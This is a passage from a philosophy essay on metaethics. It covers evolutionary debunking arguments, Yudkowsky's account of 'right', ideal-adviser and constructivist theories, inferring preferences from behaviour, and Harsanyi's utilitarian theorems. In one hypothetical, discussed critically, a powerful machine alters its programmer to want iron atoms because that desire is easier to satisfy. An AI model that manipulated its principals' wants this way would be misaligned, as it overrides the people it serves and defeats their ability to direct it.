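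The dispute depends on which beliefs we may start with. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* states Enoch's reply in terms of probability: if survival is good, our moral beliefs are moderately likely to be reliable. Suppose Anna sets r, the probability that her intuitions are reliable, at 0.5 and is 0.9 confident that survival is good. The probability that survival will seem good to her is 0.82 if her intuitions are reliable and 0.5 if they are unreliable. When survival does seem good, r rises to about 0.62. But suppose she first sets her evaluative beliefs aside, as Street demands, and is only 0.5 confident that survival is good. The probability that survival will seem good to her is then 0.5 whether or not her intuitions are reliable, so r doesn't change when it does.

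Anna's conclusion therefore depends entirely on her 0.9. If she got that number from the same intuition, she has counted the intuition twice. Enoch needs to say either that we should be highly confident that survival is good before we consult our intuitions, or that we may rely on an intuition without first showing that it is reliable.

### Would debunking undermine other knowledge?

Vavova objects to Street's argument by pointing out that we rely on our senses without first showing that they are reliable. Street seems to require a good reason to think our evaluative beliefs are true, without assuming that any of them are. Our beliefs about the physical world would fail the same test. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we learned from our senses, we have nothing left to check them with. We would also have to set aside the theory of evolution. Vavova concludes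 that the requirement leads to scepticism about almost everything, and that evolution plays no real part in the argument.

Dogramaci (2016) extends the point in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, arguing that if we can't explain our moral reliability in some sense, we can't explain the reliability of inductive reasoning in that sense either. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses the reply that Street's argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. If that is right, even what counts as good evidence for evolution would depend on our attitudes.

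Seeing a predator seems different from seeing that survival is good. Biologists explain why good eyesight helped our ancestors by mentioning the predators they saw, but they can explain why our ancestors valued survival without mentioning whether it is good. Dogramaci (2022) argues that this difference is an illusion and that evolution can explain the reliability of perception and of moral beliefs equally well. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* defends Street against Vavova and Parfit.

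Darwin's example of imaginary bee-people suggests why the difference might matter. The bee-people could start from the premise that the hive's success is good and argue, as Enoch does, that evolution led them to the truth about killing their brothers. Their argument would support their values as well as Enoch's supports ours, and nothing they later observed would count against it. By contrast, a creature that trusted bad eyesight would soon bump into things. Vavova is right that we can't justify all our beliefs from nothing, but we can still ask whether a method would have shown us any errors we had made, and perception does better on this test than moral intuition.

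Clarke-Doane asks how evolution is supposed to undermine moral beliefs. It might show that we would have held them even if they had been false, but if basic moral truths are necessary, they could not have been false. It might instead show that we could easily have held different, false beliefs, but if evolution was bound to give us the basic moral beliefs we have, we couldn't easily have held different ones. He tentatively suggests that nothing can undermine a whole class of beliefs without giving us one of these two kinds of reason to doubt them.

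The example of a broken calculator casts doubt on this suggestion. Suppose its display is stuck at 7, and we ask it for a distant digit of pi that is in fact 7. The answer could not easily have been wrong, because the digit is necessarily 7 and the calculator could not easily have shown anything else. Yet anyone who learned that the display was stuck would stop trusting the answer. Similarly, if evolution was bound to produce our moral beliefs whatever the moral truth might be, its reliability in producing them gives us no reason to trust them.

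Recent work has returned to the question of what moral knowledge would do for us. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that normative discourse often expresses truths that don't depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) outlines Williamson's reply to Street's criticism of Cornell realism. But Clarke-Doane argues that realism would be insufficient in practice even if Williamson were right, because knowing the fact of what we ought to do would still not settle what to do.

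### Judging evolution by values it gave us

Yudkowsky was once drawn to a more extreme doubt than the commenter's. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he recalls thinking in his youth that he knew nothing about morality, because he could not trust the evolution that built him. For all he knew, morality might require human extinction. He hoped that a superintelligent machine could work out the answer. He later realised that if he knew nothing about morality, he could not tell which program would be computing it.

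He came to think that his doubt undermined itself. We think evolution is a poor source of morality because it is cruel and wasteful, but we object to cruelty and waste because of intuitions that evolution gave us. If we threw out everything evolution produced, we would also throw out our reason for distrusting it. A person who believed that beavers were white, weighed 300 pounds and lived in deserts would not really have beliefs about beavers. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who rejected every moral intuition would similarly no longer be thinking about morality, and so could not be wrong about it.

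This is a good answer to the commenter, who condemned natural selection as evil and so must already have trusted some moral judgements. It works less well against Street, because she needs only the factual claim that natural selection favours whatever helps genes spread, plus the realist's own claim that moral truths don't depend on us. She doesn't need to call evolution evil. She also agrees with Yudkowsky that reflection must start from values we already have.

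Yudkowsky also accepts that our own minds determine what we are asking about when we ask what is right, and that a mind built differently might be asking about something else. This gives up the view, held by robust realists such as Enoch, that the truth about what we should do is the same whatever kind of mind is asking. Yudkowsky asks how a morality that no human argument could ever recommend to us would differ from a stone tablet that reads "Thou shalt murder". One reader of the post objected that intuitions in our DNA are just as arbitrary as words on a tablet, since we merely find both there.

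## A standard we already hold but do not fully know

Several philosophers think that even if our own minds determine what we are asking when we ask what is right, we can still get the answer wrong. In their view, what is valuable depends on the attitudes people would have if they knew more and thought harder, and nobody knows for certain what those attitudes would be. Ben could then discover that he had been wrong about the river even if there is no Book of Morality.

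### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, and that this approval is what makes it right. According to an encyclopedia text from EPFL, a Swiss university, the observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because the theory would be circular if the observer approved of actions because he already knew they were right.

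Because everyone's moral claims are about the same observer's reactions, Anna and Ben can't both be correct if she says the dam is right and he denies it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth can therefore explain genuine moral disagreement, which is hard for many theories that tie moral claims to someone's state of mind. But normal people differ in how much they love rivers. If two observers could have all the listed traits and still react differently to the dam, Firth's description would not determine whether the dam is right.

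The American philosopher David Lewis replaced the observer with ourselves. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) starts from the idea that something is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition is necessarily true. He takes valuing something to be wanting to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away wants the cigarette without valuing it. He considers conditions ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can.

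Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that our beliefs about value are automatically true. Ben can be wrong about what he would want to want if he imagined life with and without the river more fully than he ever has. The answer may also depend on who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a recurring problem for dispositional theories, which is what to say if people's dispositions do not converge.

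Lewis's paper first appeared in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989). In his contribution, Michael Smith explains why such a theory is attractive. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to motivate anyone who sincerely makes them, at least if they aren't too depressed or exhausted to respond rationally. Motivation requires desire, and desires are supposed to be distinct from beliefs. The link between the two is less mysterious if believing that an act is right is believing something about what we would desire under suitable conditions.

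Smith later argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would all want the same things. If they wouldn't, he thought, there would be no such reasons. He had pointed out in 1989 that someone could accept a dispositional analysis of moral claims and still think all such claims are false.

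### How evidence could bear on value

A realist who treats Ben's grief at the drained valley as evidence that rivers are good needs an extra premise linking informed approval to goodness. Ideal-adviser theories make a premise like this true by definition. On these theories, whether the river's survival is good for its own sake depends on what better-informed people would want, and psychologists know how to collect evidence about that.

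Suppose Ben has a credence of 0.5 that a fully informed version of himself would want him to keep caring about the river for its own sake. He meets a woman much like him who has lived through a flood and then beside a dammed river, and she is still glad she loves rivers. He thinks the probability of her reaction is 0.6 if his informed self would agree with her and 0.2 if it wouldn't, so his credence rises to 0.75. He then meets a man with the same history who stopped caring about rivers and is glad he did. If the corresponding probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, Ben's credence falls to 0.6. He can roughly check these conditional probabilities by following people like him before and after they learn what he doesn't know.

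The theory also gives Ben a way to judge the effect of the flood diaries, which made him care more about preventing the next flood. If a fully informed Ben would want him to keep that change, the diaries corrected his values. The test applies to the new want, not to how he acquired it, so a hypnotist who produced the same change would also have corrected his values, though only by luck.

Nobody has ever been fully informed, so Ben must extrapolate from people who know somewhat more than he does. And vivid information doesn't always improve judgement. Someone who had vividly imagined every road accident of the past year might never drive again, but we wouldn't necessarily take this as evidence that driving isn't worth the risk. An ideal-adviser theorist needs to say which effects of information count without choosing the ones that lead to good values.

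### A question too long to write down

Yudkowsky set out his own theory in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He begins with a child tied to a railway track. If it is right to stop the train, it is right to flip the switch that stops it, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. Each action gets its value from what it causes. But at some point we have to explain why the child should live, and citing further consequences only postpones the question.

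Yudkowsky explains what happens at the end of the chain by describing a simple machine that saves children. It searches forward from the actions it can take and backward from the situations in which the child lives, and when the two searches meet, it has a plan. If the machine had a label for the actions it should take, the label would mean "leads to the child living". In a person, Yudkowsky thinks, "should" stands for a far longer set of questions, about whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether justice has been done, and much else. It also specifies which arguments would change the person's mind. People use this standard all the time, but they can't write it out, just as they can't list their own neurons.

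He compares rightness with a property from arithmetic. Suppose our brains automatically labelled every group of objects with the remainder left after dividing their number by five. Seventeen apples and two apples would seem to have something in common, because both leave a remainder of two. Someone who knew no arithmetic might mistake this for a physical property like electric charge, but would be right that the two groups share it. Claims about rightness can likewise be true even though no physical object carries a label saying "right".

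The standard applies to situations regardless of who is judging them. Yudkowsky says that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong. He might kill them, but something other than morality would be controlling him. If "right" meant "what I currently approve of", he could truthfully call murder right after taking the pill.

People can therefore be wrong by their own standard. Earlier societies thought they should enslave defeated enemies. If their standard included a willingness to be persuaded by arguments they had not yet heard, and those arguments would have turned them against slavery, they were mistaken about what they already valued. They could have discovered this through a good moral argument, but such discovery is possible only when a person's starting values include something the argument can appeal to.

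Yudkowsky uses the same idea to answer Moore. He thinks we can sensibly ask whether happiness is good because we can't see everything that "good" stands for. If we could write it all out, and happiness were on the list, the question would seem as trivial as whether 4 equals 4.

### The two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized this theory as saying that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary soon afterwards in *Morality as Fixed Computation*.

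Yudkowsky asks us to imagine pressing 2, + and 3 on two calculators. One computes 2 + 3, and the other computes what it will itself display when you press those keys. The first is wrong if it displays 6, but whatever the second displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that people who wonder what they should do resemble the first calculator. They are asking, for example, how to keep their friends from getting hurt, and deciding on an answer doesn't make it right.

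He then describes a programmer who builds a powerful machine to do whatever the programmer wants. The machine assigns these utilities:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | +20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | +60 |

The programmer weakly wants X at first, and X is hard to get. The machine can do better by altering the programmer to strongly want Y, say iron atoms, and then producing plenty of it. Most of us would hate to be altered in this way, which suggests that we don't judge a future only by whether people in it get what they then want.

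The example refutes the idea that whatever someone wants is right. It is less clearly an objection to Ord, because altering a programmer to love iron does not make the programmer better informed. One reader of the post suggested defining people's values by facts from before the machine started running. A similar repair would define rightness by what I, as I actually am now, would attempt with full information, so that neither the machine nor the pill could change what is right.

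This repair leaves the worry that our word "right" would have referred to something else if we had had different dispositions from the start. Lewis says his own theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though it doesn't quite imply this. Yudkowsky's theory comes about as close, since he too takes the standard from minds that could have been different.

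This account still differs from Ord's summary. Someone deciding whether to stop the train thinks about the child, not about what a better-informed version of himself would do. A fully informed person might also be selfish and attempt something he knew to be wrong. Lewis could handle this case by asking what the person would want to want, but Ord's wording mentions only what the person would attempt.

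### Ord's question about Mary

Ord replied by asking where each person's question comes from. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and after that no argument would change her values again. When Mary asks what she should do, does she mean what would maximize her own pleasure or everyone's?

Yudkowsky answered that her question includes both what she cares about now and how she responds to the arguments. If we work out where the arguments would lead, we may conclude that she should maximize everyone's pleasure, and he thinks the ordinary word "should" refers to this worked-out version. This is very close to Ord's proposal. When another commenter asked why he wouldn't describe it as what people would want after hearing all the relevant arguments, Yudkowsky said he would be happy to if he could get away with it.

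He thought he couldn't, because the word "relevant" already separates influences we approve of from those we don't. We accept learning a fact as a way to change one's values and reject being drugged, but this is itself a moral judgement. People are also not very consistent, so the order in which they hear arguments may affect the values they end up with. Suppose Ben would assign −6 to the river's loss if he read the flood diaries before spending a year on the river, but would stay at −15 if he spent the year there first. Given the engineers' findings, the dam's expected utility for him would be about +4 in the first case and −5 in the second, so he would vote differently even though he would know the same facts in both.

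Ben needs an order before he can say who his ideal self is, so he can't leave the choice of order to that self. Yudkowsky accepts that the choice has to start from the values someone holds now and could be mistaken. He suggested that a machine that had to work out people's values should try many orders and see how far the results agree. One commenter asked which influences would be allowed, and whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument.

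Ord also raised the case of someone who approves of changing their values and then, with the new values, approves of a second change, to values they would originally have rejected. He asked whether two good changes had then made a bad one. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. But a series of small changes could also turn a kind person into a cruel one, even if the person found each change acceptable after making the one before. We have to use our present values to call the Greek case progress and the other case corruption.

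### Whether this is relativism

Allan Crossman, a commenter, thought Yudkowsky had described moral relativism, the view that no universal standard determines which moral claims are true. Crossman accepted that whether an action satisfies a particular person's standard is an objective fact. But he saw no objective way to show that one person's standard is more correct than another's, except by using one of those standards. Ord agreed that such a position is usually called relativism, or anti-realism.

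Other readers defended Yudkowsky. One answered that Yudkowsky takes the standard to be the same in all humans. This would leave morality relative to our species, though that may be universal enough for most purposes. Another said that a relativist couldn't condemn a mind that cared only about making paperclips, whereas Yudkowsky's theory lets us call it an abomination. But a relativist can also condemn it by human standards, which are the standards Yudkowsky uses. He admits that no moral argument would move such a mind.

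Yudkowsky gives a more ordinary case in which three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. He says that a fair division is still a third each, whether or not everyone accepts it. The psychopath is therefore behaving unfairly, but he isn't necessarily "mistaken", as the 2008 commenter said of a psychopath who didn't value human life. If fairness has no place in his own standard, even after he has heard every argument, he isn't trying to answer our question about what is fair, so he hasn't answered it wrongly.

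Anna and Ben face the same problem if their standards differ. She could truly say "The dam is right" while he truly said "No, it isn't", as on Moral Twin Earth. Yudkowsky's theory is therefore very different from robust realism, on which they would be disagreeing however their minds worked. It improves on the simple subjectivism in which people can't be wrong about what they approve of. He hopes that people with ordinary human brains have overlapping standards, but that is a claim about human psychology, and his account of "right" doesn't guarantee it.

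### Constructivism and the coherent Caligula

Street and the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard both think truths about reasons depend on what follows from an agent's own point of view. Philosophers call this constructivism. Street's version is Humean, because what follows depends on what the agent happens to value. Korsgaard's is Kantian, because she thinks anyone who acts is committed to valuing humanity.

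For Street, a claim about what Ben has reason to do is true if it follows from his values together with the non-moral facts. This fits her argument about evolution, since if there is no independent truth, we don't need luck to explain how our values came to match it. She also explains why consistency matters. Suppose someone says that she wants above all to save the river, and knows that only a petition will save it, but sees no reason to sign. In Street's view, this person doesn't really value the river in the way she says, because seeing a reason to take the necessary means is part of valuing an end. She hasn't broken a rule that applies to her from outside.

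The philosopher Allan Gibbard devised a hard case for constructivists, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose aim is to make others suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs, and all his other preferences fit his aim. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people, but tries to make this less shocking by pointing out how unlike a human being he would be. Cruel people in real life usually also want friendship, admiration or safety, so their own values may give them reasons to change. She says something similar about Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on Tuesdays.

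The rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop Caligula. Still, many philosophers think he would be making a mistake, and Street can't say so. She can ask what a realist would gain by saying it, since Caligula wouldn't listen. That is a fair point about persuasion, but the realist claims that Caligula is wrong whether or not he listens.

Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that he is. In simplified form, her argument is:

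1. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
2. She answers by relying on some conception of who she is, such as a parent, a citizen or a friend.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave them all up she would have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. She needs such an identity because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that acts for reasons. So whenever she treats something as a reason, she is treating her own humanity as valuable.
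5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so she must value humanity in other people too.

If Korsgaard is right, Caligula was never coherent, because treating cruelty as worth pursuing committed him to valuing his victims. But his preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so her argument works only if acting for reasons involves more than having consistent preferences.

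Step 4 is doubtful. Caligula needs his capacity to act for reasons in order to hurt people, but he also needs oxygen, and he doesn't have to value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard answers that his humanity is the source of the value he sees in his ends. Caligula can reply that he has no theory about where value comes from and is simply interested in suffering.

Step 5 seems weaker still. Korsgaard points out that we can't hear someone's plea as mere noise, and thinks that we acknowledge a reason when we understand it. But Caligula can fully understand that his victim has a reason to want the pain to stop, and may enjoy the torture more because he understands this.

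Enoch objects more generally that even if being an agent requires valuing humanity, Caligula can ask why he should be an agent and not a "shmagent", a creature that does almost everything agents do but without this commitment. Korsgaard's defenders answer that he can't ask this without being an agent, because asking is something agents do. This may show that he can't avoid being an agent, but it helps Korsgaard only if steps 4 and 5 also show that agents have the commitment. Even if they do, Ben already cares about the people in the town, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't settle whether a river could matter more than protecting them from a flood.

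### Inferring wants from behaviour

In all these theories except Korsgaard's, much depends on what a particular person or group values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether we could learn what people value by watching them. They were interested in machines that learn human preferences from behaviour, but their result applies to any observer. They assume the observer already knows exactly what someone would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

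The observer tries to divide this behaviour into two parts. A reward function scores actions in each situation according to what the person wants. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes the person's biases and lapses as well as their good sense. The difficulty is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward function altogether. Ben's vote against the dam fits all of these explanations:

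| What Ben wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| The river to survive | He does what serves his wants |
| The river to disappear | He does what defeats his wants |
| Nothing at all | He votes against dams whatever he wants |
| To act exactly as he does act | He does whatever scores highest at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation isn't much simpler than the others, which we would normally dismiss as absurdly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that reproduces all of Ben's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce the explanation that he wants nothing, or the explanation that he wants to act exactly as he does. Reversing a sign turns a planner that pursues its goals into one that defeats them, so the explanation that Ben hates the river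 and always defeats himself is about as simple as the explanation that he loves it.

These arguments assume a programming language in which such operations are short. The paper also claims, but does not prove, that a sensible account of a real person is more complex than the absurd ones. The evidence is that such an account would have to specify the exact strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, as the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 when they studied Allais's problem. Nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

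One objection to the conjecture is that it would also stop physicists from using simplicity to find laws of nature. Any history of the universe fits a "law" that merely lists every event in order. But the shortest program that generates that list may contain the real laws. Similarly, the shortest program for Ben's behaviour may already contain his real wants and his real way of pursuing them. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to add something to that program.

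This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't deal with the reversed sign. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra binary digit in a program halves its probability, so ten extra digits would make an explanation about a thousand times less probable. But the shorter program may not be the one in which Ben loves the river, because maximizing a score and minimizing its negative are about equally easy to program.

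*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up to the paper, gives a reason to doubt that prediction could settle the matter. We attribute preferences in this sense to find out what would satisfy people, not to predict what they will do. All four explanations predict the same vote, and we need to choose between them only because we want to know what would be good for Ben.

Later studies assume a specific model of how people choose, which rules out the most absurd explanations, and examine what remains uncertain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out what remains ambiguous under the most common models, and how far people can depart from a model before it leads to false conclusions about what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this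 to people whose patience changes with the length of the delay, such as someone who prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour even when the model is correct.

What Ben can conclude from his reaction to the fish farm depends heavily on the planner he assumes. The reaction lowered his credence that he valued the river for its own sake from 0.80 to 0.31 only because he assumed that his reactions usually reflect his wants. If he thought his reactions usually ran contrary to his wants, the two likelihoods would swap, and the same reaction would raise his credence to 0.97.

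An ideal-adviser theorist can reply that she doesn't need to recover a complete reward function. If Ben values whatever he would endorse after learning the facts and reflecting calmly, then an observer who knows how he would behave in every situation also knows what he would endorse in that situation. But she is assuming that calm, informed endorsement reveals what Ben values and that what he says in a panic doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and compare the need for them with Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. For example, Anna can learn what Ben wants from how he votes because she assumes that he votes for what he wants.

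## What "we should" says

When Ben tells the council "We shouldn't build the dam", he seems to be doing more than reporting what he wants. The 2008 commenter thought Ben was doing little more than that, and proposed that "we should do X" chiefly means that I or we will get utility from X, and that people mostly use the phrase when the utility comes from helping others. Another reader replied, "Obviously the moral should is not the instrumental should."

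Instrumental advice doesn't apply to people who don't want what it would achieve, but "You shouldn't burgle houses" applies even to a burglar who enjoys burglary. The commenter could answer that the sentence is about the speaker's wants, not the burglar's, and that the speaker wants householders to be safe. So the burglar example doesn't refute the proposal by itself, but it makes the proposal depend heavily on the clause about helping others.

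The phrase "I or we" also leaves open whose utility is meant. A dam that is certain to work raises Anna's utility and lowers Ben's. If "we should" is about the speaker's utility, Anna is right to say it and Ben is right to deny it. If it is about the town's utility, we need some way to combine their two utilities into one number.

### Harsanyi's two kinds of preference

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist Harsanyi offered a way to do this by distinguishing two kinds of preference a person can have. Her subjective preferences are the ones she ordinarily acts on. Her ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she had an equal chance of being put in the place of anyone in her society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances.

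Suppose Dora and Emil are the only members of a society that must choose between two policies. Policy X gives Dora a utility of 10 and Emil 2, while policy Y gives Dora 6 and Emil 7. Dora prefers X for herself. But if she had an equal chance of being Dora or Emil, her expected utility would be the average of their utilities, which is 6 under X and 6.5 under Y, so from an impartial standpoint she prefers Y.

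| | Dora | Emil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Policy Y | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Policy X, Dora's scale doubled | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Policy Y, Dora's scale doubled | 12 | 7 | 9.5 |

Dora can therefore say "We should adopt Y" and vote for X. Harsanyi thought it regrettable but conceivable that a person would disapprove of an unequal distribution of income and still fight for it because it made him richer. If "we should" reported the speaker's own utility, Dora's statement would be false.

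Harsanyi's distinction also affects how to read the commenter's clause about altruism. He classed even what the economist Kenneth Arrow called a person's "values" as subjective, although they take ethical considerations into account. So satisfying Dora's ordinary concern for Emil still satisfies a subjective preference. On Harsanyi's account, "we should" corresponds to what she would prefer if she gave her own position no special weight, regardless of how much she enjoys helping.

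Each person's scale is still arbitrary, and the last two rows of the table show that doubling Dora's numbers gives policy X the higher average. Harsanyi noted that this problem remains even when two people have identical preferences between gambles. Before Dora can say what "we" should do, she needs a rate for converting her units into Emil's.

A second theorem of Harsanyi's doesn't ask anyone to imagine being someone else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why it leads to adding. Suppose Dora and Emil can each have a good outcome or a bad one, and compare two ways of tossing a coin. On the first, heads gives both of them the good outcome and tails gives both the bad one. On the second, heads favours Dora and tails favours Emil. Each person has a half chance of the good outcome either way. If two gambles are equally good whenever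 they are equally good for everyone, these two are equally good. Writing V for moral value, and listing Dora's outcome first, we get:

½V(good, good) + ½V(bad, bad) = ½V(good, bad) + ½V(bad, good)

If V(bad, bad) is 0, the value of Dora and Emil both doing well equals the value of only Dora doing well plus the value of only Emil doing well. The general theorem is that if moral preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and follow everyone's interests in this way, they must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

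Someone who cares about equality can reject the first step. The first toss guarantees that Dora and Emil end up equal and the second guarantees that they don't, which could matter even though each person's chances are the same in both. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Philosophers dispute whether it assumes that we can compare one person's utility with another's, gives us a way to do so, or neither. Harsanyi thought that a rational, impartial person must act as if she had made such comparisons, even if she lacks the facts to make them objectively.

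Amartya Sen objected that utilities in this sense may not measure how well off people are. Suppose the original figures for Dora and Emil do measure well-being, but the best gamble for a person is the one with the highest expected square root of well-being, so each extra unit counts for less the better off the person already is. Adding square roots gives about 4.6 for X and 5.1 for Y. If Dora were really twice as well off under both policies, the totals would be 5.9 and 6.1, and Y would still rank higher despite its lower average well-being. This rule favours the worse off, and it is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem ties our attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life, but doesn't specify what that attitude is.

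Others object that averaging ignores that Dora and Emil are separate people, so a gain for one can't make up for a loss to the other. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, replies that we can't speak of gains and losses until we have chosen a starting point. Policy X sacrifices Emil for Dora's benefit if we start from Y, but policy Y sacrifices Dora for Emil's if we start from X. Our intuitions do pick starting points, but not consistently. People who have just received either a mug or a chocolate bar won't trade it for the other.

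Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, raises a more practical problem. Dora knows that she is Dora, so telling her what would serve her interests if she didn't know this gives her no selfish reason to support Y. Baron observes that a perfectly altruistic person, who counted herself as one person among others, would choose the same rule. The imagined ignorance might therefore persuade someone who is already altruistic, which brings us back to the commenter's clause.

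### Whether "we should" requires altruism

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

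We can add altruism by giving each player a utility equal to her own payoff plus *a* times the other's. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *a* is above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better when *a* is above 1/4.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Best choice if the other cooperates | Best choice if the other defects |
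|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

At exactly 2/3, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does, and above 2/3 it is always better. Two players who are altruistic enough can then each say "I should cooperate" in the instrumental sense, and the commenter's analysis works well.

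But "We should both cooperate" doesn't require altruism. Two entirely selfish players can also say it, because each would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. Neither gains from her own cooperation, however, so on the utility analysis "We should both cooperate" is true while "I should cooperate" is false for each of them. In a moral argument, someone who agreed that we should both cooperate but said that she herself had no reason to would seem to be withdrawing part of her agreement.

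Gibbard discusses a case in which people might close this gap through fairness instead of altruism. Two fathers stand on opposite banks of a river in which two canoes have capsized. Each father's two children are in the canoe farther from him. He can save either both children near him or one of his own. If both fathers favour their own children, each loses a child, but if both save the nearest children, nobody dies. They could agree to do this even if neither cared about the other's family.

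Now suppose only one of them will be on the bank, and they don't know in advance which. They would still do better to agree that whoever is there will save two of the other man's children rather than one of his own, because the unlucky man then loses one child instead of two. The man on the bank can tell himself that the other would have done the same for him. If he learns that the other would have broken the agreement, he loses that reason. A purely benevolent man would still have his reason, since saving his own child would still mean that two children drown instead of one. The man who relies on the agreement and the benevolent man might both have said "We should save as many as we can", but for different reasons.

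Altruism isn't sufficient for "we should" either. Baron points out that if you like Berlioz and I don't, I can still enjoy giving you a Berlioz recording without thinking that people should give each other recordings. He thinks morality essentially involves endorsing norms, which means trying to get people to follow a standard in a whole class of cases. "Please don't wear that perfume around me" expresses a preference without endorsing a norm. Some norms, such as driving on the left, need no altruism, because everyone wants to do what the others do.

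Baron's theory explains why the commenter associated "we should" with helping. Suppose that endorsing a norm gets one listener to do an extra amount of good, G, for you and for each of N other people, and that you give each of those people a weight A compared with yourself. The endorsement is worth G + AGN to you. If A is only 0.01 and N is 1,000, that comes to 11G, of which 10G is altruistic. People who care a little about many others would therefore have mostly altruistic reasons for telling each other what they should do. But this is a claim about why people say "we should", and it doesn't make altruism part of what the words mean.

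### Whether Anna and Ben disagree

Suppose Anna says "We should build the dam" and Ben answers "No, we shouldn't." If each is reporting their own utility, they don't contradict each other. Stevenson raised this objection to defining "good" as "desired by me". The objection still applies if the utility comes from helping others, because Anna could get utility from helping families and Ben from protecting the valley for people who love it.

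Harsanyi's version does better if Anna and Ben are both talking about what someone with an equal chance of being anyone in the town would prefer, and agree on how to compare utilities. They then contradict each other, and at least one is wrong about people's preferences or the arithmetic. But Harsanyi says that preferences "from a social standpoint" always belong to a given individual. If Anna compares utilities at one rate and Ben at another, each can correctly report their own impartial preference, so they again don't contradict each other.

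Expressivists locate the disagreement in the attitudes themselves. A. J. Ayer left little room for it, since he thought that people who express opposite feelings about an action don't contradict each other, and that their real arguments are about facts. Stevenson addressed this problem with his idea of disagreement in attitude. R. M. Hare addressed it by treating moral claims as prescriptions for what to do in every case of the same kind. Anna prescribes the dam and Ben prescribes leaving the river alone, and the town can't obey both. Simon Blackburn's programme, quasi-realism, aims to explain everything that makes moral talk look factual, including our calling moral claims true or false, without assuming any moral facts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), most philosophers who now think moral claims express something other than beliefs follow this programme.

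In Gibbard's version, thinking about what we ought to do is thinking about what to do, and a judgement that we ought to do something is much like a plan. Anna can plan a holiday by the sea and Ben one in the mountains without disagreeing, because they can both go. But people also plan for situations they will never be in, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March, so two people can plan differently for the same situation and so disagree. No complete plan for the town's choice could include both building the dam and leaving the river alone.

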